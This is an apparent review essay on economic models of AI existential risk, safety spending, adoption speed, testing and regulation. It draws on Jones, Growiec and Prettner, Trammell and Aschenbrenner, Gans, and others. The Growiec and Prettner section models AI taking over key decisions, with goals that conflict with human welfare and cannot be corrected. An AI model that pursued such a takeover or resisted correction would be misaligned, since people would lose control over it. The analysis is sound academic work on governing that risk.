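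Longer lives raise the acceptable extinction risk far more than infinite wealth does. Jones explains that lower mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units", since both concern whether people are alive, and that the ceiling on utility doesn't limit the value of extra years. In the example, the planner discounts the future at 1 per cent a year, and 1 per cent of people die each year from ordinary causes. Halving mortality cuts the combined rate from 2 to 1.5 per cent, which makes a constant stream of utility worth a third more. A 25 per cent chance of losing everything would cancel that gain, which accounts for most of the 29 per cent in the table.

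Jones finds that a planner who cares more about future generations is more cautious only if AI leaves mortality unchanged. When he lowers the discount rate by 1.45 percentage points, the singularity cutoff for θ = 2 falls from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent, but if AI also halves mortality, the cutoff rises from 30 to 91 per cent. The 91 per cent figure depends heavily on the assumption of a constant birth rate, under which lower mortality makes the population grow faster for ever. A planner who barely discounts the future gives that growth enormous weight. Jones checks the result in a simpler model with a fixed number of births, no discounting and lifespans that double, and finds that the planner would still accept a very high risk, up to 50 per cent.

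These cutoffs also assume that only AI can halve mortality. If ordinary medicine would do so a few decades later, AI would only bring the benefit forward by those decades, and the acceptable risk would be lower. Jones notes that the model also leaves out the possibility that waiting might give safety work time to reduce the risk. He adds that it treats a 10 per cent chance of extinction as equal to the certain death of 10 per cent of the population, though many people think the chance of extinction is worse.

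### Breaking the risk into four probabilities

The risk in Jones's second model is one number. Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, in *The Economics of p(doom)*, build it up from four. AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people arrives with probability p₁, and then takes over the main decisions with probability p₂. Its goals conflict with human welfare from the start with probability p₃. If they do not, they may go wrong later, and p₄ is the probability that the AI would then be unable to correct them. The probability of extinction or permanent loss of control is

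p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

If all four are 0.5, the result is 19 per cent. If they are 1, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.5, it is 20 per cent. These results are close, but the prospects behind them are very different. In the first case, the AI fails to arrive half the time. In the second, it always arrives, and in 70 per cent of cases it speeds up growth while people remain in charge. A planner could reasonably refuse the gamble in one case and accept it in the other.

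Growiec and Prettner assume all four probabilities and present the values only as illustrations. They also assume that explosive growth requires an AI takeover, because slow human decisions would otherwise hold the economy back. The takeover therefore brings both the largest gain and the danger. The planner's choice would be much easier if AI could produce very fast growth with people still in charge.

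In Growiec and Prettner's model, a planner decides how high a probability of doom to tolerate and how much to pay to eliminate it. With bounded utility, the planner would tolerate very little risk and pay a great deal to remove it. Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world spends too little on AI safety. But showing this also requires knowing how much risk the extra money would remove.

### How much to spend on reducing the risk

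Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, accounts for how spending affects the risk. He starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4 per cent of its GDP when facing a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 per cent. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person.

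Jones does not claim that 4 per cent was the right amount. The comparison also leaves out a difference in incentives. A person who stayed at home in 2020 lowered their own chance of infection, but nobody can lower their own risk of extinction by acting alone.

In the model, AI development goes ahead whatever the planner does, and the planner chooses only what share of income to spend on safety over the next ten years. A single risk of extinction follows at the end of that period. In the main example, this risk is 1 per cent without any spending, and half of it cannot be removed. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of the rest. The planner counts only people alive today and has a θ of 2.

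Jones finds that the best share of GDP to spend each year on reducing extinction risk is 15.8 per cent, which lowers the risk from 1 to 0.67 per cent. The best share is 8.3 per cent if the initial risk is 0.5 per cent, 5.9 per cent if spending can remove only a fifth of the risk, and 29.5 per cent if the planner also values a future generation as large as the present one.

Since nobody knows the right inputs, Jones then draws them at random 10 million times, with the initial risk between 0 and 2 per cent. The average share is 8.1 per cent of GDP. It is zero in a third of the draws, mostly those where the risk is small and hard to reduce, and at least 1 per cent in about two thirds.

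These shares seem too high for the model's inputs, at least in the March 2025 version. Spending 15.8 per cent of GDP for ten years costs about 1.6 years of GDP and lowers each person's risk of death by a third of a percentage point. Jones values the life that would remain after ten years at about 120 years of consumption, so the benefit is worth only about 0.4 years of consumption. The mismatch appears to arise because the model measures the value of life in years of consumption but the cost of safety in ten-year periods.

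When both are in years, the best level of spending under the same equations is zero at an initial risk of 1 per cent. Spending becomes worthwhile at a risk of about 2.4 per cent. The best share of GDP to spend is 8.3 per cent at a risk of 5 per cent, and 15.8 per cent at a risk of 10 per cent. Large spending can still be justified after this correction, but only with a risk that high or some concern for future generations. Jones cites a survey in which the median AI researcher put the risk at 5 or 10 per cent.

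### Is it safe to stand still?

In Jones's 2023 paper, the planner can always avoid the danger by not using the AI. Trammell and Aschenbrenner drop this assumption in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024). If society already has dangerous technologies, such as nuclear weapons, halting progress would leave it with them indefinitely.

Their simplest model has no planner. The hazard rate depends only on the level of technology, which keeps rising. The chance of surviving forever is e^(−H), where H is the hazard rate added up over all future time. If technology stopped advancing while the hazard rate was above zero, the rate would stay constant, H would grow without limit, and a catastrophe would be certain to happen eventually. Long-run survival is possible only if the hazard rate falls towards zero quickly enough.

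Suppose society must pass through a dangerous stage of technology, with a 0.1 per cent risk of catastrophe each year, before it reaches a safe one. If the stage lasts 100 years, the total risk is 9.5 per cent. If progress is twice as fast, the stage lasts 50 years and the total risk is 4.9 per cent. If there is no safe stage, a catastrophe is eventually certain at either speed. Faster progress therefore never raises the total risk in this model, even if it makes the next few years more dangerous.

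The result holds only if every relevant technology speeds up together, vaccines as well as engineered viruses. In a counterexample from Trammell and Aschenbrenner, the hazard rate is the level of technology multiplied by a safety factor that falls as 1/(1 + t)², where t is time in years, so safety improves at the same rate however fast technology advances. If technology grows as the square root of 1 + t, the cumulative hazard H is 2 and the chance of survival is 14 per cent. If it grows as (1 + t)^1.5, H is infinite and the chance of survival is zero. The effect of faster progress therefore depends on whether safety speeds up too.

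### The rise and fall of risk

To explain why safety might keep pace, Trammell and Aschenbrenner introduce a planner who can pay for it. Technology sets the most that people could consume, A, which grows at a fixed rate. The planner lets them consume a share x and gives up the rest to reduce risk, either by paying for protection or by forgoing dangerous ways of producing things. The hazard rate is

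kA^α x^β,

where k, α and β are assumed numbers, with α above zero and β above both α and 1. Because α is positive, new technology makes the world more dangerous if the planner does nothing. Because β is larger than α, society can always make itself safer by holding consumption steady and putting all the gains from progress into safety. This is an optimistic assumption about what safety spending can achieve, and the model needs it. Without it, the only way to avoid a catastrophe would be to let consumption fall to zero.

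While people are relatively poor, they value extra consumption so much that the planner sacrifices none of it for safety, and the hazard rate rises as technology advances. As they get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more. The planner eventually starts to give up some consumption for safety, and the hazard rate falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", by analogy with pollution that first rises and then falls as a country gets richer.

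In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, long-run survival is possible only if θ is above 1. The utility from an extra 1 per cent of consumption then shrinks towards zero as people get richer, while the value of the future does not, so it is worth giving up a growing share of potential consumption for safety. The hazard rate eventually falls exponentially. With logarithmic utility it falls only in proportion to 1/t, so the total hazard over all future time is infinite and long-run survival is impossible. The strong risk aversion that allows survival here makes the planner in Jones's model stop using AI early.

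Trammell and Aschenbrenner's numerical example begins in 1949, with growth of 2 per cent a year, a discount rate of 2 per cent and θ = 1.5. The hazard rate is now about 0.1 per cent a year and peaks roughly 25 years from now, and the chance of surviving for ever is about 65 per cent. A sudden jump in technology equal to ten years of progress would raise that chance by only 0.7 percentage points. They accept that speeding up protective technologies while slowing dangerous ones could well do more.

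The planner in the example spends nothing on safety yet, although the risk is already about 1 per cent per decade. In Jones's 2025 model, spending nothing is also optimal at that level of risk, once lives and costs are expressed in the same units. Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider this feature of their example potentially unappealing. It results from their formula for the hazard rate. With a slightly different formula, the planner would start spending on safety while the risk was still rising.

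Expecting faster growth also raises safety spending before the growth arrives, because a planner who expects a richer future has more to lose. A permanent rise in the level of technology affects safety spending much as a lower discount rate does. Even a planner who cares little about the distant future would therefore make that future safer by getting rich sooner.

### When the danger lies in each new step

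All of this concerns state risk, the danger of living with a given level of technology. Developing a new technology can itself be dangerous, as when a laboratory first switches on an AI whose effects nobody can predict. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this transition risk and model it by making the hazard rate proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power ζ.

If ζ is 1, running two experiments at once is exactly as risky as running them one after the other. Total risk then depends only on how many steps society takes, and the speed of progress has no direct effect on it. Jones's 2023 model works this way. Going faster reduces total risk if ζ is below 1 and increases it if ζ is above 1. If all the risk is transition risk, existing technology is harmless, so stopping altogether is the safest course.

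Faster growth looks better when a planner responds to the danger. Once safety spending has begun, a brief acceleration lowers the total risk as long as ζ is below 1 + β/(θ − 1). With the example's values of β = 2 and θ = 1.5, this limit is 5. The limit is so high partly because the model lets one safety measure protect against many experiments at once, as testing wastewater for new viruses does. Protective equipment, by contrast, is needed in each laboratory. Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that other plausible models might not favour acceleration.

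*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models both kinds of risk together with safety research. An AI developer that slows down spends longer at each level of capability, which adds state risk. The risk from each step forward does not depend on how quickly the developer takes it. But slowing down also gives safety researchers more time to reduce both risks before the next step. Whether it helps therefore depends on how dangerous each level and each step are and how productive safety research is, so it can't be determined from the planner's attitude to risk alone.

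A later version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025) states the main result more cautiously. The growth rate that minimises total risk is typically above zero and "may easily be high". Faster growth increases consumption and reduces risk up to that rate, but beyond it more consumption comes with more risk, which is the trade-off Jones studies.

### What if nobody is in charge?

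The models differ in what the planner controls, but in all of them a single decision-maker weighs the whole gain against the whole loss.

| Model | Assumed | Chosen by the planner | Derived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones (2023), first model | growth from AI, yearly risk | years of use | total risk |
| Jones (2023), second model | effects of AI on growth and mortality | whether to adopt | highest acceptable risk |
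| Growiec and Prettner | four probabilities, growth in each scenario | whether to develop AI, payment for safety | highest acceptable risk, willingness to pay |
| Jones (2025) | initial risk, effect of spending | share of GDP spent on safety | remaining risk |
| Trammell and Aschenbrenner | growth of technology, formula for the hazard rate | safety spending at each date | path of the hazard rate, chance of survival |

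When the planner's choice determines the risk, it is endogenous in the same sense as in Polasky and colleagues' fishery model. One decision-maker sets the risk and bears all the consequences.

One criticism is that no planner exists to make this choice for everyone. A commenter in a 2019 forum discussion, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, objected that countries may spend on war and dangerous technology because they fear being conquered, however rich they are. Jones himself ends his 2025 paper by noting that AI laboratories' actions have huge externalities and that the outcome without intervention is almost certainly inefficient.

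The usual reply is that the planner's answer is only a benchmark. A small extension of Jones's 2023 model, not found in his paper, shows how that benchmark can be used. Suppose the world consists of two equal blocs, each with its own AI. Each AI raises its own bloc's consumption by 10 per cent a year and adds 1 percentage point to everyone's yearly risk of extinction. A planner would consider the total risk of 2 per cent a year and never start. But each bloc controls only its own 1 per cent, so with θ = 2 it uses its AI for 4.5 years. Together they create a 9 per cent chance of extinction, and each bloc's expected utility is about 3 per cent lower than if neither had started. One needs the planner's answer to tell that all of this use was excessive.

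This reply works less well for Trammell and Aschenbrenner. Jones asks what society should do, and his answer holds whether or not anyone does it. Their claim that faster progress lowers total risk is partly a prediction about how governments will behave. When the danger grows with technology, the claim holds only if governments eventually spend more on safety as their countries get richer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that a bad enough policy could reverse their result, though they argue that the failure would have to be severe and lasting. An arms race between rich countries could be such a failure.

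## What if using AI is how society learns of its dangers?

In the models of Jones and of Trammell and Aschenbrenner, the planner knows exactly how dangerous AI is. Acemoglu and Lensman's planner does not, but learns at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. Other economists assume that people learn about the danger partly by using AI, which can reverse the argument for a slow start.

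In these models, society's belief about whether AI is dangerous is endogenous because it changes with adoption, but the danger itself is fixed. Similarly, prescribing a drug to more patients makes doctors more likely to notice if it damages the liver, but doesn't change whether it does. A harmful drug still does more total damage as more patients take it.

### How much does use teach?

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, sets out a simple version, which *Economic Policy* published in 2025. A planner chooses how widely to use AI in each of two periods, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (everywhere). Each unit of use brings a benefit b. With probability μ the AI is harmful, and each unit then also does damage d, which is larger than b. The damage may go unnoticed at first. If the AI is harmful, the planner finds out by the end of the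 first period with probability x₁, the level of use in that period. If no sign of harm appears, the belief that AI is harmful falls from μ to

μ(1 − x₁) / [μ(1 − x₁) + 1 − μ].

If μ is 30 per cent and x₁ is one half, there is a 15 per cent chance that the planner discovers harm and the belief rises to 100 per cent. Otherwise it falls to about 18 per cent. Using AI therefore moves the belief up or down from 30 per cent, which makes the planner's next decision more likely to be right. It does not make AI look safer on average, because the average of the two beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, is still 30 per cent.

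This example uses the illustrative values b = 1 and d = 5, and gives the second period 0.9 times the weight of the first (β = 0.9). A planner who could learn nothing would use AI only if μ were below b/d, or 20 per cent. If μ is 30 per cent, full use loses 0.5 on average in the first period, but it also reveals whether the AI is harmful. If it is harmless (a 70 per cent chance), the planner keeps using it and gains 1 in the second period, which adds 0.63 to the expected total. If it is harmful, the planner stops. Full use is therefore worth 0.13 overall, and the planner should adopt AI everywhere despite expecting it to do more harm than good at first. This remains true up to μ = (1 + β)b/(d + βb), or 32 per cent.

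A half-scale trial would be worse than either full use or none. It would lose 0.25 in the first period and gain only 0.09 later, because a planner who saw no harm would still put the chance that AI is dangerous at 18 per cent. This result depends on Gans's assumption that the chance of discovering a danger rises in proportion to use. If society learned the most from the first few users, a small trial could be best.

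All of this assumes that the planner can stop using AI. When Gans makes adoption irreversible, use in the second period cannot fall below x₁, so discovering the danger protects only the part of the economy that has not yet adopted AI. The value of learning is βμ(d − b)x₁(1 − x₁), where x₁ is the chance of discovering the danger and 1 − x₁ is the share of the economy that has not adopted AI. This value is largest at x₁ = ½, so the planner often does best with partial adoption.

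### Using AI or waiting for news

Gans compares this with "lab learning", his term for the learning by waiting that Acemoglu and Lensman assume. The table gives the best level of first-period use for the same numbers, assuming that one period of waiting reveals a harmful AI half the time.

| Belief that AI is harmful | No learning | Learning by use, reversible | Learning by use, irreversible | Learning by waiting, reversible | Learning by waiting, irreversible |
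|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 15% | 100% | 100% | 73% | 100% | 0% |
| 22% | 0% | 100% | 44% | 0% | 0% |
| 30% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 35% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Learning by waiting never gives the planner a reason to adopt sooner. Learning by use does so whenever the planner is moderately pessimistic and can reverse the decision. If adoption is irreversible, learning by use makes an optimistic planner more careful and a mildly pessimistic one bolder. (The January 2024 manuscript gives higher limits for pessimistic planners. It has a sign error in the reversible case, and in the irreversible case it does not check whether the planner would do better by adopting nothing.)

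Calls for a pause partly assume that laboratory tests can reveal AI's dangers before people use it widely. Gans argues that these tests can find an AI system's direct effects but not those that depend on how people respond to it. A social media algorithm might look harmless in a test but change behaviour once millions of people use it. Laboratory tests are more reliable when the process being studied is the same outside the laboratory, as with many medicines and building materials. They may also be the cheapest way to learn, so Gans recommends trying to make them more accurate.

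Society also learns only about the technology it uses. Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, models two competing designs, either of which may be harmful. If every firm uses design A for a period and no harm appears, the planner becomes certain that A is safe but knows no more about B than before. If A proves harmful, switching to B means moving to an untested technology.

This can give a planner a reason to put more research into the leading design instead of splitting it between both. After enough improvement, the leading design may be worth using even if it is harmful. The argument works in Gans's basic model because the harm stays the same as quality improves. It would fail if damage grew in proportion to the technology's capability, as Acemoglu and Lensman assume, and exceeded the benefits.

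### Testing on a few people first

Gans's planner learns little without exposing much of the economy to AI. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, assume instead that giving an algorithm to a handful of users for one period reveals all its harm. They call this beta testing, the software term for trying out a product on a limited group. Their model also has a self-interested company, rather than a planner, making the decisions.

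The company first chooses how novel to make its algorithm. A more novel algorithm is worth more to users, but its side effects on society are harder to predict. The company then either tests the algorithm or releases it to everyone, and in the second period it decides whether to sell or withdraw it. The company suffers from the side effects only as much as any one household does, so in a society of 99 households and one company, it would go on selling an algorithm that did up to 100 times as much harm as good.

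Guerreiro and colleagues prove that a company will design riskier algorithms than a planner would want even if a regulator requires a test and approves only algorithms that do more good than harm. The company still chooses how novel its algorithm is, and an approved algorithm can do nearly as much harm as good, almost all of which the company ignores when the harm falls on others. Mandatory testing without the power to refuse approval is even less effective, since the company can learn that its algorithm is harmful and sell it anyway.

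Making the company pay for all the harm solves every part of the problem, because the company then faces the planner's costs and benefits. It chooses the right level of novelty, tests when it should and withdraws harmful products without being told to. But a company may be unable to pay. Suppose an untested algorithm would earn 10 and has a 5 per cent chance of doing damage of 1,000. The expected damage is 50, but if the company can never owe more than its revenue, it expects to pay only 0.5 and will release the algorithm at once.

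Capped liability works much better after a test. A company that knows its algorithm would do 1,000 of damage also knows that it would lose all its revenue, so it has no reason to sell. Guerreiro and colleagues therefore recommend combining mandatory testing with liability. In their model, this combination achieves the planner's outcome whenever testing is worthwhile, even with the cap. It also delays algorithms that were safe enough to release immediately, but they consider this a small drawback because a test is short compared with a product's life.

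Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) later changed this conclusion in a new version of *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, which lets the company be more optimistic about its product than society is. Liability then fails even without a cap, because a company that expects to do no harm also expects to pay nothing. A tax on expected harm could correct for this optimism, but only if the regulator knew how optimistic the company was, and companies would claim to be pessimistic to pay less tax.

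The solution in the new version is a two-stage rule. The regulator first either allows full release or limits the algorithm to a certain number of test users, then uses the results to approve or withdraw it. This achieves the planner's outcome without the regulator needing to know what the company believes. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing, the restricted release of the Claude Mythos model that Anthropic announced in April 2026, as an example of a company choosing such a test for itself.

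Disagreement about risk only partly explains why approval succeeds in the new version. The company has already designed its algorithm when the model begins, so it cannot respond to the approval rule by choosing a riskier design, which is why approval failed in the 2023 version. A real regulator may face companies that are too optimistic and also choose how much risk to build in, a combination that neither version's main model covers.

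### When the company sees the evidence first

The regulator in Guerreiro and colleagues' model sees the test results, but in practice a company may keep some of what it learns to itself. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo study a regulator who does not even know what kind of evidence the company might find, or how soon. They look for the policy that does best if the company's evidence arrives in the way that is worst for society.

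A fixed fee combined with a hard limit on development ensures that the company stops voluntarily only when society would also want it to stop. Below the limit, the company pays nothing extra for developing the technology further. Because the company favors the technology more than society does, any news bad enough to make it stop would make society want to stop too. A charge that rose with development could make the company stop when society would prefer to continue.

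The hard limit protects against what Koh and Sanguanmoo call weak optimism, in which the company becomes just confident enough to continue, but not confident enough for continuing to be good for society. The invented example below has three stages of development. A safe technology brings a gain of 1 at each stage, while a dangerous one does increasing damage, half of which falls on the company.

| Stage | Damage if dangerous | Company continues if its belief in danger is below | Society would continue only below | Company's belief | Society's expected loss |
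|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 16.7% | 9.1% | 16% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 20 | 9.1% | 4.8% | 9% | 0.89 |
| 3 | 40 | 4.8% | 2.4% | 4.7% | 0.93 |

The company has good reason to grow more confident, since no disaster has occurred. But the potential loss grows faster than its confidence, so society's expected loss rises at every stage. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that under many policies without a hard limit, such as a tax proportional to development, the worst-case loss can be arbitrarily large. They think this pattern is natural when harms are rare and extreme, as with an engineered pandemic, because each year without a disaster makes the technology look safer.

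Their later paper, *Technology Speed Limits*, models a company that can learn by waiting as well as by doing. Some side effects might appear only after many people have used a product for many years, so neither a short trial on a million people nor a long trial on a hundred would find them. Learning by doing is risky because scaling up is irreversible, but waiting delays the benefits.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove two theorems about the adaptive speed limit, which caps the technology at the scale the regulator would choose if it were in charge and had only its own evidence.

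According to their first theorem, no policy has a better worst-case guarantee than the speed limit. If the company knows nothing that the regulator doesn't, the regulator can do no better than choose the path itself, so no policy can guarantee more than that. The speed limit never does worse than this. The company is keener than society to adopt AI, so any news that makes it go more slowly than the cap allows is a good enough reason for society to slow down too. The guarantee holds whatever the company learns and however much keener it is, within the range of preferences that the model allows.

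The second theorem shows that, if the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the speed limit is the only time-consistent policy with the best guarantee. A policy is time-consistent if the regulator never reaches a point where another rule for the remaining periods would be at least as good in every case and better in some. Other policies can offer the same guarantee at the start, for example by rewarding the company for going all the way up to the cap. But the regulator would later want to drop such a reward, because it discourages the company from stopping early when it gets bad news.

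"Worst case" here refers to what the company might learn or want, not to the worst thing the technology might do. The regulator still maximises average welfare using its own estimate of how likely and how large the harm is. If it badly underestimates the danger, the cap will be too high, and neither theorem protects against that error.

Koh and Sanguanmoo also describe an extension in which people can make a dangerous technology safe, for example through safety research or new laws. The rate at which this happens may fall as the technology spreads, because large-scale harms are harder to mitigate. The danger is then no longer fixed, and expansion can prolong it.

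Suppose the technology has a 20 per cent chance of being dangerous, and that mitigation succeeds at a rate of 10 per cent a year at small scale and 2 per cent at large scale. With no other news, the chance that it is still dangerous after ten years is about 7 per cent if society has kept it at small scale and 16 per cent if society has used it at large scale. Waiting therefore improves safety as well as providing information. Koh and Sanguanmoo state that both theorems still hold, with a cap that accounts for this extra benefit.

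### Would the warning come in time?

In the reversible version of Gans's model, early use of AI is valuable because it can reveal harms and the planner can then stop using it. If the first sign of danger is a catastrophe that kills everyone, no one survives to stop, so this reason for faster adoption disappears. Gans is mostly concerned with other harms, such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks. He associates the fear of catastrophe mainly with a future artificial general intelligence rather than today's AI.

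Use can still reveal a catastrophic danger if smaller harms come first. A small extension of Gans's model, not found in his paper, shows how reliable these warnings would have to be to justify full use. Suppose AI has a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous, full use brings a benefit of 1 per period, and β is still 0.9. If AI is dangerous, the first period brings either a harmless warning, after which the planner stops, or the catastrophe. The expected benefit is 1.81. If the harm from the catastrophe would be 100 times one period's benefit, full use is worthwhile only if at least 82 per cent of dangerous AIs would give a warning first. If the harm would be 1,000 times that benefit, the figure is 98 per cent.

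Some people expect such warnings from AI. Guerreiro and colleagues quote Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who says that the risks are real but that the only way to address them is to "ship product and learn". In June 2026, Koh and Sanguanmoo wrote that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems was premature in hindsight. They argue that more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and that building them had taught people a great deal, so a pause might have left society as ignorant as before.

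Their own work on weak optimism is a reason to be careful with this argument. How much a quiet period proves depends on how likely a dangerous technology was to cause smaller failures during it. If that chance was 80 per cent, a quiet period lowers a 10 per cent belief in danger to about 2 per cent, but if it was 10 per cent, the belief falls only to about 9 per cent. The second case is plausible for dangers that appear only above a certain level of capability or use, like the wobble of the Millennium Bridge.

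Small tests may not be safe either. The 2026 version of Guerreiro and colleagues' model allows for catastrophic harm, but the harm is proportional to the number of users. The first few testers also provide the most information per person, so in the model it is always best to test on someone, however terrible the possible harm. This reasoning makes sense for disinformation, which does little damage when few people see it. But if an AI system could help a single user create a pandemic, a test on a thousand people might be nearly as dangerous as full release. Restricting the test to trusted users would lower that risk, but they are less likely to reveal what a malicious user could do.

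If laboratory tests or safety research can uncover the danger, waiting is the safer way to learn about it. Otherwise, delay only postpones the same decision, and the planner again faces Jones's problem of weighing the benefits of AI against a risk that nobody can safely learn more about.

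## What if wider use makes a catastrophe more likely?

In most of the models in which society learns about AI, wider use affects how much a disaster would destroy or how soon people notice the danger, but not how likely a dangerous technology is to cause a disaster. Acemoglu and Lensman chose this assumption mainly for simplicity, but also because people may recognise many misuses early. At the end of their paper, they accept that early adoption might in practice raise the risk or speed up learning, and leave both possibilities to later work.

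### Does the danger depend on use?

Assuming a fixed hazard rate makes most sense when the danger is a hidden property of the technology, as with the drug that may damage the liver. The argument about early recognition also fits this case, because the "disaster" in Acemoglu and Lensman's model is largely the discovery of the danger, which can happen even if nobody uses the technology.

A fixed rate is also reasonable if a single misuse is enough to cause a catastrophe. If a criminal needs only one copy of an AI system to design a weapon, the danger begins when the system becomes available and hardly grows when thousands of banks and hospitals start using it too.

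The assumption is much weaker for systems that depend on one another, because the number of users is then part of what causes a catastrophe. If banks, hospitals and power companies all run the same AI model, one flaw can stop them all on the same day, and none can step in for the others. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, note that the Bank of England, the European Central Bank, the Financial Stability Board and the International Monetary Fund have each warned that AI could make financial firms behave alike.

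How the total hazard rate changes with wider use depends on how a disaster would happen. If each user might cause one independently, the rate is proportional to the number of users. If a disaster requires two users' systems to interact badly, the rate is roughly proportional to the number of pairs of users, so doubling the users roughly quadruples it. If one user is enough and someone is sure to try, the rate jumps as soon as the technology is available and then stays flat.

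### Two new effects that pull in opposite directions

A small extension of Acemoglu and Lensman's model, not found in their paper, illustrates what changes when the hazard rate depends on use. Suppose that a dangerous technology has the hazard rate

λ(X) = λ₀ + λ₁X,

where X is the share of sectors that use it. If λ₀ is 1 per cent a year and λ₁ is 4 per cent, a dangerous technology has a 39 per cent chance of causing a disaster within 50 years when nobody uses it, and a 92 per cent chance when everybody does. As long as λ₀ is above zero, the disaster eventually comes at any level of use, so adoption changes when it happens and not whether it happens. If λ₀ is zero, society can avoid the disaster for good by never using the technology.

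Let V be the value of all future output, net of damages, under the planner's best plan while no disaster has happened, and let E[W] be the expected value of what remains if one happens now. The planner's equation is

ρV = Y − μλ(X)(V − E[W]) + V̇,

where Y is current output, μ is the belief that the technology is dangerous, and V̇ is the rate at which V changes over time. Part of V̇ comes from learning. The belief falls at the rate λ(X)μ(1 − μ), and each unit by which it falls changes V by −V_μ, where V_μ is the effect of a higher μ on V.

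When one more sector adopts the technology, the planner gets the same gain and runs the same risk of irreversible damage as before, with λ(X) in place of λ. There are also two new terms:

−μλ₁(V − E[W]) and −λ₁μ(1 − μ)V_μ.

The first term is negative because wider use makes society more likely to lose V and be left with W. The second is positive because V_μ is negative, meaning that the outlook is worse when the technology is more likely to be dangerous. If wider use would have made a disaster more likely, a year without one is stronger evidence that the technology is safe, which improves the outlook.

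The two terms combine into a simpler one. Let V_D be the value of carrying on with the current plan if the technology is in fact dangerous, and V_S its value if the technology is safe. Then V = μV_D + (1 − μ)V_S. Since the plan is already the best one, a slight change in belief affects V only by changing these weights, so V_μ = V_D − V_S. The sum of the two new terms is therefore

−μλ₁(V_D − E[W]).

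V_S has dropped out, so the planner only has to ask whether, if the technology is dangerous, it would be better for the disaster to happen now or for society to carry on without knowing about the danger.

The table gives the answer for Acemoglu and Lensman's example, with the new technology growing at 2.6 per cent, λ₀ at their 5 per cent and a very small λ₁. The last three columns are measured in years of the economy's output with the old technology. Multiplying them by μλ₁ gives the terms.

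| Years without a disaster | Optimal adoption | Cost of a likelier disaster | Benefit of faster learning | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3% | 25 | 51 | +26 |
| 30 | 29% | 44 | 81 | +37 |
| 40 | 78% | 111 | 117 | +6 |
| 50 | 100% | 165 | 130 | −35 |

For the first 40 years, the fact that wider use makes a disaster more likely is a reason to adopt slightly more. A disaster in year 30 would hit the 29 per cent of sectors using the technology and warn the rest. Without that disaster, a dangerous technology would stay in use for another 20 years on average, and by then every sector would be using it. The effect reverses at around year 41, when few sectors are left to warn. The effect is fairly small at first. If λ₁ is 1 percentage point, the net benefit in year 30 is worth about 2 per cent of what a sector would produce with the old technology, while the direct gain from switching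 is worth 20 per cent.

A small firm ignores both effects because its own choice barely changes the hazard rate or what society learns. Ignoring the hazard pushes adoption too high, but ignoring the learning is a new reason for adoption to be too low. The corrective tax gains a component, μλ₁(V_D − E[W]), that is the same for every sector. In the example, this component lowers the tax for 40 years and raises it afterwards, even for a firm that would bear all the damage in its own sector. This somewhat supports Acemoglu and Lensman's suggestion that society might experiment by adopting a technology in a few sectors first.

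This all assumes that society survives the disaster and can respond to it. If the disaster kills everyone, W is zero and the net effect is −μλ₁V_D. This is negative as long as life under the current plan is worth living, even if the technology is dangerous. Faster learning still offsets part of the expected loss, but never all of it.

### When use raises both the chance and the size of a crisis

In four models published in 2026, part of the damage depends on what many people or firms choose to do. Only *Cognitive Debt* makes both the probability and size of a crisis depend on the use of AI.

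In this model, people who hand their thinking over to AI get more done, but they lose some of their ability to reason and check results without it. They also build up "cognitive debt", a stock of work that they could not have produced or checked themselves. The debt does no harm while the AI works. When the AI fails or is given a problem it can't solve, people must work without it, and output falls in proportion to their debt. The paper cites a field experiment in which management consultants who relied heavily on AI did worse than a control group on tasks beyond the AI's abilities.

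The danger to society depends on leverage, Ω, which is total debt divided by total unaided ability. The probability of a crisis is

1 − e^(−cMΩ^γ),

where M measures how far a few AI systems dominate the market, and c and γ are assumed numbers. M matters because people who use the same system are exposed to the same errors. The loss in a crisis is the amount by which the exposed debt exceeds society's capacity to find and correct mistakes, and this capacity shrinks as people lose their skills.

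People estimate the risk of a crisis from how often crises have happened, so their estimate falls after each quiet period. If they start at 30 per cent and lower the estimate by 5 per cent of its value each time, it reaches 11 per cent after 20 quiet periods. As the estimate falls, they use more AI, which raises leverage and the true probability of a crisis. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, by contrast, a long quiet period justifies more confidence, because nothing people do in the meantime changes the hazard rate.

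A crisis does not necessarily end this reliance on AI. People who have to keep up their output may respond to an AI failure by using even more AI, because they have become less able to work without it. The paper recommends a tax on AI use that rises during quiet periods, much as regulators require banks to hold more capital in a boom.

These results depend partly on the paper's assumptions. The gap between perceived and true risk arises only if people learn in the wrong way, and the paper acknowledges that someone who understood the model would not necessarily become more confident in quiet times. The paper also assumes that debt compounds faster than skills fade. In its simulation, debt grows by 10 per cent per period and skills shrink by 4 per cent, so leverage would rise by 15 per cent per period even if nobody took on new debt or learned anything. The proof that leverage rises leaves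 out the practice that people could use to reduce their debt.

The paper requires the probability of a crisis to rise at a constant or increasing rate as leverage grows, and also to approach 1. No curve can do both, because one that never flattens would eventually pass 1. The paper's formula for this probability does flatten. With cM = 1 and γ = 2, the probability is 22 per cent at a leverage of 0.5, 63 per cent at 1, 89 per cent at 1.5 and 98 per cent at 2.

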